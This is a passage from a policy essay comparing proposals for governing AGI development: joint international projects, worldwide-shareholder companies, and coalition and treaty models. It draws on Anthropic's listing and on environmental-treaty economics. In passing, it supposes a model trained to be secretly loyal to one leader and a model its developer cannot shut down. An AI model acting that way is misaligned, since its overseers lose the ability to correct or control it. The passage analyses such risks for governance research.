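Counting the voteless shares would cause the opposite problem. If a major decision needed two-thirds of all the equity, and neither companies nor countries in good standing could vote, the only votes would come from the founders' 67 percent of the equity. Any founder with more than a third of one percent could then veto any major decision. Negotiators would have to settle which shares count before anyone could say how much control the allies had.

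The allies could block some decisions but could not pass any without the United States, because they can never reach a majority on their own. Enforcement is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the allies could limit training only through the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote and therefore American agreement. This is a weakness if the greatest danger comes from a model that the project trains and uses internally before releasing anything.

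### Why Washington might agree

MacAskill thinks the United States would gain enough from the project to accept these limits. Allies would share the cost and could promise the United States first access to new chips. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help build AGI if no single country controlled it, and so might some Americans who would hesitate to join a purely government project.

MacAskill wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition and then bargain with Washington. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets, stop their citizens from working on American AI, or build a rival project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power to whoever builds it first.

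MacAskill thinks a deal is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. Expecting one would make allies more desperate for a share of control, but would also make Americans value control more. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as being on the scale of electricity or the internet. In that case, cost savings would matter most to them, and those savings would have to be worth more than the freedom to decide alone.

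### Two other designs

The idea of a single project is older than MacAskill's plan. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a treaty organisation that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and compared its facilities with those of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Belfield's version is a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies.

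| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Belfield's allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, with others free to buy in | Any country that signs | The United States and democratic allies |
| Who decides | The United States on ordinary matters, two-thirds on major ones | No voting rule proposed | The United States, after consulting the others |
| What happens to rivals | Members ban runs above 10^27 operations | Members ban runs above 10^24 | The project gets the newest chips first, and perhaps all of them |
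| Location | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A neutral country such as Singapore | The United States |
| Pace | Get far ahead, then slow down when necessary | Advance only after proving the last model safe | Build a larger model if the last stage went well |

MAGIC is by far the most cautious proposal. Its limit on training compute is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's and would have barred anyone outside the project from training another GPT-4, which Belfield estimates took 2 × 10^25 operations. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

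Hausenloy and colleagues concede there is little evidence yet for such designs. The project might therefore have no powerful general model to offer its members for years. To keep them interested, MAGIC would first build narrow systems for science and medicine, check that the results were safe to release, and share them with every member. *Taking control* (2023) later tied MAGIC to a global cap on computing power, so that its researchers could work without racing anyone.

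MAGIC leaves open the hardest political questions: whether governments would accept the ban and who would judge that a model was safe enough. Open membership helps countries that would otherwise have no say, but a project that releases nothing until every member is satisfied is very different from one in which 51% of members can order a release.

Belfield thinks equal votes or consensus would risk deadlock or an American defeat, so the United States would probably make the decisions and allies would influence it by complaining or threatening to leave. He models the partnership on the F-35 programme, which he acknowledges is notorious for delays and overspending. His partnership would count as a national project with foreign investors if the test is whether one government can reverse a decision alone.

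It would, however, be easier to start. The partners would agree on a pilot, order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model. They would build a bigger cluster only if that went well, so no government would have to risk hundreds of billions of dollars upfront. Allies could use the model over the internet or receive copies for licensed companies to run, under supervision similar to that for nuclear fuel.

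Belfield also argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because a US president who wanted to use AGI in a surprise attack would have to hide the plan from several governments and companies or persuade them to join it. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on allies knowing what happens inside the project. If they only receive a finished model, they might learn of an attack at the same time as everyone else.

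### Would a monopoly need fewer inspections?

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that a monopoly might need less intrusive monitoring than an agreement to limit AI. An agreement lets states and companies keep their large data centres, so inspectors have to find out what each one is doing. Under a monopoly, nobody outside the project has enough chips to build transformative AI, so inspectors mainly have to look for hidden chips. If the project were far enough ahead, potential rivals might not try to catch up.

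The idea comes from the start of the nuclear age. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, concluded that inspection alone could not make countries secure, because officials would argue endlessly about which nuclear work was peaceful. The report recommended that an international authority control every stage of nuclear work, including the uranium mines. The plan failed, and the superpowers built nuclear arsenals.

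Emery-Xu and colleagues examined arms treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. This weakens the case for AI arms control, but it doesn't much strengthen the case for an international monopoly, because no major power has handed such a technology to an international body either. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the easiest agreement to achieve would be a nuclear-style one, in which a few powers keep the technology and stop it spreading.

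The argument about inspections also has a practical problem. Companies need enormous numbers of chips to run models for their customers, and many of those chips could also train new models. If the project sold its models but let private companies run them, there would be large data centres everywhere, and inspectors would again have to find out what each one was doing. The project could avoid this by running every powerful model itself, but it would then control a large part of the world economy. MacAskill's exception for approved outside runs creates more work, because inspectors would have to examine models as well as count chips to judge whether a model can automate research.

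### Military secrets

Intelsat was mainly a commercial system. Armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications, so the United States could share the civilian network without sharing its military one. Even so, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information.

The same split may not be possible with AGI. A model that can design a drug or write software could probably also plan a cyberattack or analyse intelligence, and partners with access to its weights would have all of those abilities. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, who already share secrets, or giving full technical access only to a few founders. It also hopes AI could monitor whether anyone was using the models for military purposes.

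Limiting membership would make leaks less likely, but it would exclude the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the countries whose chip industries give the allies most of their leverage. Giving them shares without technical access might keep them in the project, though they would then have to trust what the other members told them.

Secrecy is also harder than some of the proposals imply. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to work in separate groups, cut off from the internet and under lifestyle monitoring, and to face prison for leaks. They cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which about 130,000 people worked on. That project concealed its purpose mainly from the public, and Soviet spies infiltrated it. Belfield says that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important of them, was a British citizen. American officials who oppose sharing AGI with allies could cite the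 same example.

### If the host seizes the project

Suppose American troops seized the project's US data centres on the day the project built AGI. Under MacAskill's plan, the other founders could disable the chips with their kill switches, and the US government would hold only one piece of the encrypted weights. But many of the engineers would probably be in the United States and would know how to retrain the model. If the original run had used all of the project's chips for three months, the half in the United States could repeat it in about six, provided the Americans could get those chips working again.

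Switches that permanently destroyed the chips would give the allies more time, but someone could also ruin hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment by mistake or during a dispute. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use the switches alone.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest a cruder safeguard, putting the machines where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. MAGIC's neutral site would qualify, as Singapore could not defend itself against the United States or China. The threat would work only if governments were prepared to start a war over the project. Belfield's partnership has no comparable protection, since all of its clusters would be in the United States. Allies could leave in protest, but if AGI already existed, it would stay in the United States.

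### Losing the rivals

A monopoly would also remove competitors that can find each other's mistakes. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. If every expert in frontier AI worked for the same project, fewer outsiders would be able to find such a flaw, and insiders might be reluctant to embarrass their employer.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western developers would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply, while a monopoly could keep its best ones for itself. Someone could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to one leader if no independent experts could examine it. A joint project could let several companies adapt and sell its models, but unlike independent competitors, those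 companies would need permission that the project's managers could later withdraw.

The effect on racing is harder to predict. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, under the same assumptions as before, three Western developers and one Chinese developer would face a 75% risk of disaster, and merging the Western three would reduce it to 50%. But the benefit could disappear if China saw the merger as a threat and enmity between the two sides doubled. If enmity rose from half its maximum to the maximum, the risk would be 50% both before and after the merger.

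Forethought expects China to respond to a single project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal Western models. The project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the monopoly MacAskill proposed just over a year later. The two partly answer different questions. In 2024 Forethought compared one Western project with several, while MacAskill also compared an international project with one that the US government ran alone. If the US government were going to take over AGI development anyway, giving eight allies a say over the most important decisions would be an improvement, but Forethought denies that a takeover is inevitable.

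MacAskill calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but without much confidence. He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, especially when he compares the project with well-regulated private companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished and says there are no current plans to continue it. The comparison between a jointly owned monopoly and well-regulated companies therefore remains largely unresolved.

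## The case for AI companies with worldwide shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model instead of a joint government AGI project. In this model, one or more companies build AGI, investors everywhere can buy their shares, and the host state writes the safety rules. Legal and physical barriers make it hard for any government to seize the companies. Bostrom sees today's AI industry as an imperfect version of this model, so he is partly arguing for keeping what already exists. He isn't very confident in the idea and published it mainly so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

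### Bostrom's example company

His example is AGI Corp, a publicly traded American company. People, pension funds and governments around the world buy its shares, including governments that the United States regards as rivals. He suggests that any one foreign country might hold up to about 20%. If there is only one such company, friendly governments help it get ahead by subsidizing it or denying chips to its competitors, and it may buy up competitors itself. He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

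The US government could still ban a dangerous product or stop AGI Corp from training a more advanced model. But it would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreign owners sell. Data centres in several countries would make a seizure less rewarding. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys that the American data centres need in order to keep running. If nine countries had keys and the machines needed four, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the machines down.

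AGI Corp could have three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each and the same right to profits. Suppose it issues 1,000 shares and makes $100 billion a year:

| Shares | Votes per share | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in class A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| 90 in class B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| 10 in class C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

A foreign country that bought 200 class A shares would reach the 20% limit and receive $20 billion a year, but have only 1.7% of the votes. Someone with six class C shares would receive $600 million a year and could outvote everyone else combined. A limit on shares therefore does little to prevent one shareholder from controlling the company, unless it also applies to votes.

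Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. He suggests that only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the shares with extra votes. The United States could also use those shares to reward countries that join its chip controls.

### Property law against treaties

Bostrom's first reason for preferring companies is that courts have protected property for centuries, while an international AGI project would need untested rules. He also thinks American law protects a foreign shareholder better than a foreign treaty partner. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. But if the government takes private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay compensation, and foreign owners can sue for it.

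Without shared ownership, a country may have to rely on agreements between governments, which can be weak. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. But in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from technology that British scientists had helped create, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense.

The constitutional protection is only a right to compensation, so if the government seized AGI Corp and paid a fair price, the shareholders would still lose their votes and any later profits. Compensation can also be slow. In Bostrom's example of the Black Hills, the United States took the land from the Sioux in 1877, and the Supreme Court awarded about $100 million for it in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

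Governments can also freeze foreign assets in a crisis, as Bostrom acknowledges. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and China would surely expect the same treatment for its shares in AGI Corp if it went to war with the United States.

### Owning part of a rival

His second reason is that foreign owners would have less incentive to race against or sabotage a company that pays them. The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrates how large this effect could be. With two equal teams, maximum enmity and the same assumptions as before, the risk of disaster is 50%. If each side owned 20% of the other's company, the winner would keep 80% of the prize and the loser would get 20%. Each team would then choose a safety level of two-thirds, and the risk would fall to 33%.

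That result holds only if the prize is money. Dividends would not compensate China for losing military superiority. Bostrom accepts that the United States might refuse to export its best AI even to countries that own part of the company. He expects rivals to keep their own projects for now, though perhaps smaller or less urgent ones.

The third reason, and a strong one, is speed. A company can sell shares abroad next month without a treaty or a large public budget. But the parts of the model that would constrain the United States are much harder to put in place. No government has promised to leave AI companies alone or given foreign states keys to American data centres.

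### Measuring who is left out

Bostrom also argues that worldwide shareholding would be less unequal than a project run by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96.

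Bostrom estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. No standard database measures it, so he starts from an estimate of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The wealth estimate covers only adults, and Americans are slightly under 5% of the world's adults, so the comparable figure for the US project would be about 0.95. Worldwide share ownership is therefore slightly less unequal than the US project, even though Bostrom favors the US project by assuming that every American would have an equal stake.

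The comparison is less informative for an international project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's people. If all those people owned equal stakes, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, the same as for world share ownership. The plan gives Americans more than the other founders, but it also sets aside a tenth of the equity for countries outside the project.

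Giving people the right to buy shares is also a limited way to spread wealth. A nurse in Kenya who pays $97 for a share gets something worth about $97. She gains only if the company does better than investors expected, while earlier shareholders keep the gains that made the share worth $97. Bostrom thinks taxes on AI profits would spread the benefits further, though he notes that most of the tax would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

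### Where he thinks companies lose

Bostrom compares his model with three government projects, including a purely American one based on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. He thinks companies would be safer because a dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the government, and because a secret state project could more easily concentrate power. There is some evidence for his view in the history of the Manhattan Project, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed.

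He thinks a joint laboratory like CERN would be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. He prefers Intelsat because it expected to make a profit, but he wants private investors as well as governments. Wealthy Americans with money in the project would then have a reason to oppose a seizure.

He concedes that international projects might have several advantages. China might be more willing to close its own AGI projects for a joint one than for an American company, even if it could buy shares in that company. An official partnership between governments might also look more legitimate, and other countries could probably negotiate better tax terms in a treaty. At the current American corporate tax rate of 21%, a country that owned a fifth of a company with $1 trillion in profit would have a claim to $158 billion after tax, compared with $200 billion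 from an untaxed project.

The first concession is the most damaging, because if the main purpose is to stop a race with China, whether China would stop matters much more than tax or dignity.

### Who owns the developers

Anthropic moved closer to Bostrom's model on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest such sale on record. Technology companies, including Taiwan's TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares closed at about $97, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

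Before Anthropic's listing, most people abroad could own part of it only indirectly, for example through Amazon shares. They can now buy a share with a vote, but the founders kept control. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Each founder has another 1.6% of the votes through personal holdings, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they have about 61% of the votes, although The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their stake in Anthropic at only about 10%.

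These figures allow a rough test of Bostrom's comparison. If everyone except the founders held Anthropic's shares and votes as unequally as people hold shares worldwide, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the founders' holdings would raise the coefficient to about 0.92 for profits and about 0.965 for votes. Anthropic would therefore distribute profits more equally than his US-only project, but votes slightly less equally.

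A separate trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The founders can also lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. This begins a 450-day transition, after which their special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

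Other leading American developers also separate ownership from control:

| Developer | Main owners | Who has control | How people abroad can invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%), the founders, funds and the public | The founders, with a trust that elects most directors | On the stock market since November |
| OpenAI | Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter each after the October 2025 reorganisation; later funding has diluted them | The foundation, which appoints the board | Privately, or through investors such as Japan's SoftBank |
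| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes | On the stock market |
| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes | On the stock market |

Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic. Their shares gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

Foreign states have invested too. Singapore's GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Qatar's state fund and a Canadian pension fund joined a $13 billion funding round in 2025. The Qatari fund wanted exposure to AI for business, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). Abu Dhabi also owns part of the company, and Biddle's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasts this with the company's warnings about repressive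 governments. Bostrom's model would encourage more owners like these, since it is open to investment from rival states.

The total foreign stake in Anthropic is unclear. The prospectus does not name most investors who own less than 5%, although such a stake could be worth up to $65 billion at the first day's closing price. It also does not show what voting rights each sovereign fund has. A fund with 2% of the ordinary voting shares would have about 1% of the total vote. The quarterly reports that large fund managers must file on US-listed shares should reveal more in 2027.

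### What the United States lets foreigners buy

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign stakes for risks to national security. Since 2018 it has been able to review even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. A small, passive stake usually escapes review. The committee can limit an investor's votes and access to information as a condition of approval, and the president can block a deal.

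CFIUS handled 347 cases in 2025, and the president prohibited two deals and ordered the buyers to sell, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that one order that year undid an acquisition from 2020, so a foreign buyer can lose a stake years after buying it. The United States is also testing a faster process for investors from friendly countries. The system is therefore fairly open to foreign money but stricter once that money brings influence, which is the combination Bostrom wanted to avoid.

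China faces further barriers. Banks largely shut institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong out of Anthropic's share sale, partly because of American arms-trade rules, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. One Chinese technology founder's family office tried to buy through a trust in the British Virgin Islands. Investors from China and Hong Kong had also been excluded from the June share sale of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, but they could buy shares once trading began. Shares bought that way may make individual investors richer, but they give Beijing very little reason to trust an American company, and a Chinese stake close to 20% looks out of reach.

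### Shareholders, citizens and the host state

Many people object that AGI will affect everyone, while shareholders vote according to their wealth. Bostrom agrees that this is unfair but asks what the realistic alternative is. He says that people in poor countries would have even less influence over a US government project, and that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf. His answer would be stronger if the shares on sale carried more voting power, since a charity that bought every Anthropic share on offer in November would still have lost any ordinary vote to the founders.

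Readers raised related objections when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. One, who had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, opposed giving founders and early investors a fortune for work that he thinks endangers everyone. Bostrom replied that governments should hesitate to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but could tax enormous gains at a higher rate. Another reader feared that a company's leaders might build an AI that served them rather than the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials can abuse their positions too, and that under his model both the company and the government can stop a project. Both are American, however, so other countries would have no veto of their own.

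A host state can also override any company's charter. When Anthropic's models were suspended in June, its owners kept their shares, but foreign shareholders lost access to the models along with everyone else. Bostrom's barriers would not have prevented the suspension, because he wants the host state to keep its power over unsafe products. He hopes that influential investors will resist anything more drastic, but researchers at Amazon, now Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, wrote the report that led to the suspension.

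American politicians have also begun to discuss government stakes in AI companies. OpenAI has talked about giving the US government 5%, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% stake in large AI firms with seats on their boards, according to Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. If a company issued enough new shares to give the government half, a foreign fund with 2% would be left with 1%. Bostrom accepts redistribution through taxes but says rates near 100% would be confiscation. The Sanders plan falls between ordinary taxation and confiscation, and foreign investors would have no vote in Congress when it decided how much to take.

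Property law may be even weaker in other host states. One reader pointed out that China is the second most likely home for a leading AGI company and gives investors less protection. Bostrom replied that this makes his model less likely there but no less desirable. Foreigners who buy Alibaba's shares in New York already face this problem, because they own part of a Cayman Islands company whose claim to some of the Chinese business rests on contracts.

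Shareholding also does little for people harmed by an accident. A shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth. If an AI caused $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a $1.3 trillion company could lose their entire investment and victims would still bear most of the cost. Governments could make developers buy insurance, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any insurance available to the company would cover.

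## Can a coalition form in time, hold its members and move outsiders?

If an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay, governments have a strong reason to work together to prevent one, but each also has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for environmental treaties. Their best-known result is that a treaty that requires real sacrifice will keep only a few members. This result fits some AI risks well, but for others the main difficulty is trust, which calls for a different remedy.

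### Why only four of twenty states stay

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep a treaty, so a treaty's members have to want to stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett examined the consequences in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and gave a version with very little mathematics in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

A state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. Because *b* is less than *c*, no state restrains itself alone. If *k* states form a coalition and all restrain themselves, each gets *kb* − *c*. If none do, each gets 0. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for the coalition only if *k* is at least *c*/*b*.

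Now suppose the coalition is larger than it needs to be. A member that leaves saves *c* and loses only *b*, because the others still gain by carrying on without it. It is better off by *c* − *b*, so it goes. Members keep leaving until one more departure would make restraint pointless for the rest. At that size, a member that left would end the whole arrangement and lose its own share, so everybody stays. The stable coalition is the smallest whole number of states at or above *c*/*b*. (If *c*/*b* is itself a whole number, members at that size only break even, and Barrett adds one more.)

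With 20 states, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, the coalition has four members. Each member gets 0.5 (4 minus 3.5), while the other sixteen states contribute nothing and get 4 each. A fifth member would get 1.5 (5 minus 3.5), so it prefers to stay outside and get 4. Together, the twenty states get 66, which is 20% of the 330 they would get if all of them took part.

A bigger coalition can be stable only when there is less to gain from it. In one of Barrett's examples, all 150 countries cooperate, but each gains only 1, a benefit of 150 minus a cost of 149.

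States that deal with each other year after year can punish a cheat later, but the punishment here is to stop showing restraint, which hurts the punishers too. If one of twenty states cheated, the other nineteen would each have to give up 15.5 to punish it, and they would probably rather renegotiate. Barrett finds that when a treaty can use only threats its members would want to carry out, the largest group that can cooperate fully in this example is again four.

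A penalty on outsiders can make joining worthwhile. A state gains *c* − *b*, or 2.5 here, by staying out, so it prefers to join if the penalty exceeds 2.5 and is indifferent at exactly 2.5. But a small coalition may be too weak to impose a penalty that large. If each member can impose only 0.25, perhaps by closing its own market, four members can impose 1, which is too little to attract a fifth. A state becomes willing to join only once ten others have. A club with fewer than ten members shrinks back to four, and one with more than ten grows to twenty. A clause that binds nobody until eleven states have signed would get the club past this threshold.

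The model treats all states as equal, which is a bad assumption for AI. Kolstad (2014) lets countries differ in size and finds that size doesn't change the incentive to join but does change what a coalition achieves. A coalition of four could be a great success if it included the United States and China, but would be a failure if its members were Iceland, Norway, Kenya and Singapore. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the pessimistic consensus rests on particular examples of costs and benefits.

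Real treaties have more members than the theory predicts. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives an average of 25 countries for environmental agreements. He thinks treaties that leave some things out may hold more members. For example, a climate treaty might limit emissions but not investment in clean technology. If an expected member stays away, the others sign a short deal and wait for it to return. Countries then invest little, because a country with more clean technology would have to accept deeper cuts in the next round. The low investment also hurts the absent country, which gives it more reason to join. An AI treaty that limited training but left safety research to each member might work similarly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

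### When one developer can undo everyone's safety

In Barrett's model, each state's restraint helps by the same amount regardless of what other states do. Whether that holds for AI depends on how dangerous a single careless developer is.

Suppose there are three developers, and a careful one never causes a disaster. If each careless developer has a 5% chance of causing one, a single developer's care raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 4.5 percentage points when the other two are careless and by 5 when they are careful. This case is close to Barrett's model. But if each careless developer has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, one developer's care achieves almost nothing unless the others are careful too. It adds 0.9 points when they are careless and 90 when they are careful.

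In the extreme case, each state gets a benefit of 20 if all of them hold back and nothing if even one does not. Holding back still means giving up 3.5. No state gains by free riding when the others hold back, because it would keep the 3.5 but lose the 20. The risk for each state is that another will drop out and make its sacrifice pointless. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others do so is at least 17.5% (3.5 divided by 20). A single other state therefore has to be only 17.5% reliable, but if there are nineteen others who decide independently, each has to be about 91% reliable.

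Such an agreement needs assurance more than penalties. Governments have to see that the others are keeping their word, and they benefit from limiting how many states matter. Penalties and payments are still useful for a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated or expects to win the race safely, because one such government is enough to wreck the agreement.

Barrett's description fits accidents and misuse whose harms add up, such as break-ins like the one at Medicare, fraud and most cyberattacks. Each careful developer makes the world a little safer, so a coalition that leaves some out is still useful. The all-or-nothing description fits a model that could help almost anyone make a pandemic virus once its weights are public, or one that its developer cannot shut down. It also fits the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues want. In these cases, a coalition of twenty middle powers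 would achieve very little, while the United States and China could achieve a great deal until other countries caught up.

Governments barely need a coalition to address a third kind of risk. If a developer's poor security or unreliable models mainly harm its own country, *b* is greater than *c*, so the government should act alone.

### Tariffs in a model, and a trade ban in practice

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus simulated a world of 15 regions in which club members agreed on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff left many outside. This suggests that a small penalty can enforce a modest rule but may not be enough for a demanding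 one. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is optimistic if the outsider is the United States.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best real example of a coalition influencing outsiders. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that the threat was enough and members never had to impose the ban. Outsiders believed the threat because carrying it out would benefit members by stopping production from moving abroad.

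The treaty also paid poorer countries to join. They had easier limits at the start but the same final target, and from 1990 a fund covered their compliance costs. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), 183 nations ratified the treaty and global emissions of the chemicals fell by more than 95%.

The ozone treaty addressed an easier problem than most treaties do, however. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from obeying it even if no other country had. Officials expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, and the cost of replacing CFCs was low by comparison. In Barrett's terms, *b* exceeded *c* for the most important member. Americans had already halved their purchases of aerosol sprays, and their government had banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

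Industry began to support limits on CFCs when it had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told the Senate in the 1970s that the ozone theory was speculative. In 1986, after progress on substitutes, it supported an international freeze. Producers like DuPont were in the best position to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. European producers were further behind on substitutes, and the British government, influenced by Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted controls for years. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had developed substitutes in secret.

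Frontier AI has no such substitute yet. A company that gives up its next model has no harmless product to sell that does the same job, although narrow systems for medicine or science might do part of it. The Montreal Protocol is therefore an encouraging precedent for rules that cost developers little, such as incident reporting and outside testing, and especially for rules that leading companies already follow, since these would mostly burden those companies' rivals. It is poor evidence that a trade ban could enforce a halt to frontier training, because countries would have to give up the technology without a replacement.

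### What a coalition could withhold

An AI coalition could pressure outsiders in at least four ways, which differ in who controls them and how long they would last.

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it hurts | What wears it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, with Taiwan and South Korea | Within months for new data centres; installed chips keep running | Chinese chips, smuggling and more efficient training |
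| Lithography machines | The Netherlands, with German, Japanese and American suppliers | Years for new machines, perhaps months if engineers stop servicing old ones | A rival machine that works in a factory |
| Cloud access | The United States, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Hours or days | Data centres owned by others |
| Markets for AI services | The EU and other large buyers | At the next product launch | Dependence on the best models, or developers that can do without the revenue |

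The United States controls the two sources of leverage that work fastest. A coalition that includes it can put heavy pressure on almost any country except China. Without the United States, members are left with lithography and access to their markets. If they used either, Washington could retaliate by stopping shipments of the American light source inside ASML's machines or by putting tariffs on European cars.

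Withholding chips slows a country's AI progress but doesn't stop it. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and better methods also double what each chip can achieve. Its effective computing power then grows fourfold each year, and a perfect embargo would reduce that to twofold. After two years, the country would have four times its original computing power instead of sixteen. That is a large loss, but a government that expected AGI within those two years might accept it rather than submit to inspections.

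Using leverage also gives the target a reason to end its dependence. American export controls have encouraged China to fund its own chip industry since 2022. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, Dutch lithography gives a coalition leverage over China for only a few more years, and chips made near the end of that period will keep running well into the 2030s.

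Market access may last longer as leverage, and it has moved the United States before. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming election. Barrett notes that President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones would have started. An AI coalition would lack the EU's advantages in that dispute. A court that both sides had accepted ruled in the EU's favour, and the EU's tariffs would have hurt mainly the United States, whereas blocking American AI models would also hurt Europeans.

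The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how penalties can fail when offenders have to impose them on themselves. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But it could avoid this by demanding a looser limit for that period before agreeing to join, or by missing the target again. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percentage points above its target. An AI treaty that relied on each member to fine its own national champion could easily fail in the same way.

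### What inspectors could check in 2026

How much verification helps depends on which of the two kinds of risk is involved. Barrett's coalition of four would stay at four even with perfect inspectors, because his 1998 model already assumes that members keep their promises, and the sixteen outsiders never made any. But where one developer can undo everyone's safety, reliable checks may be most of what an agreement needs.

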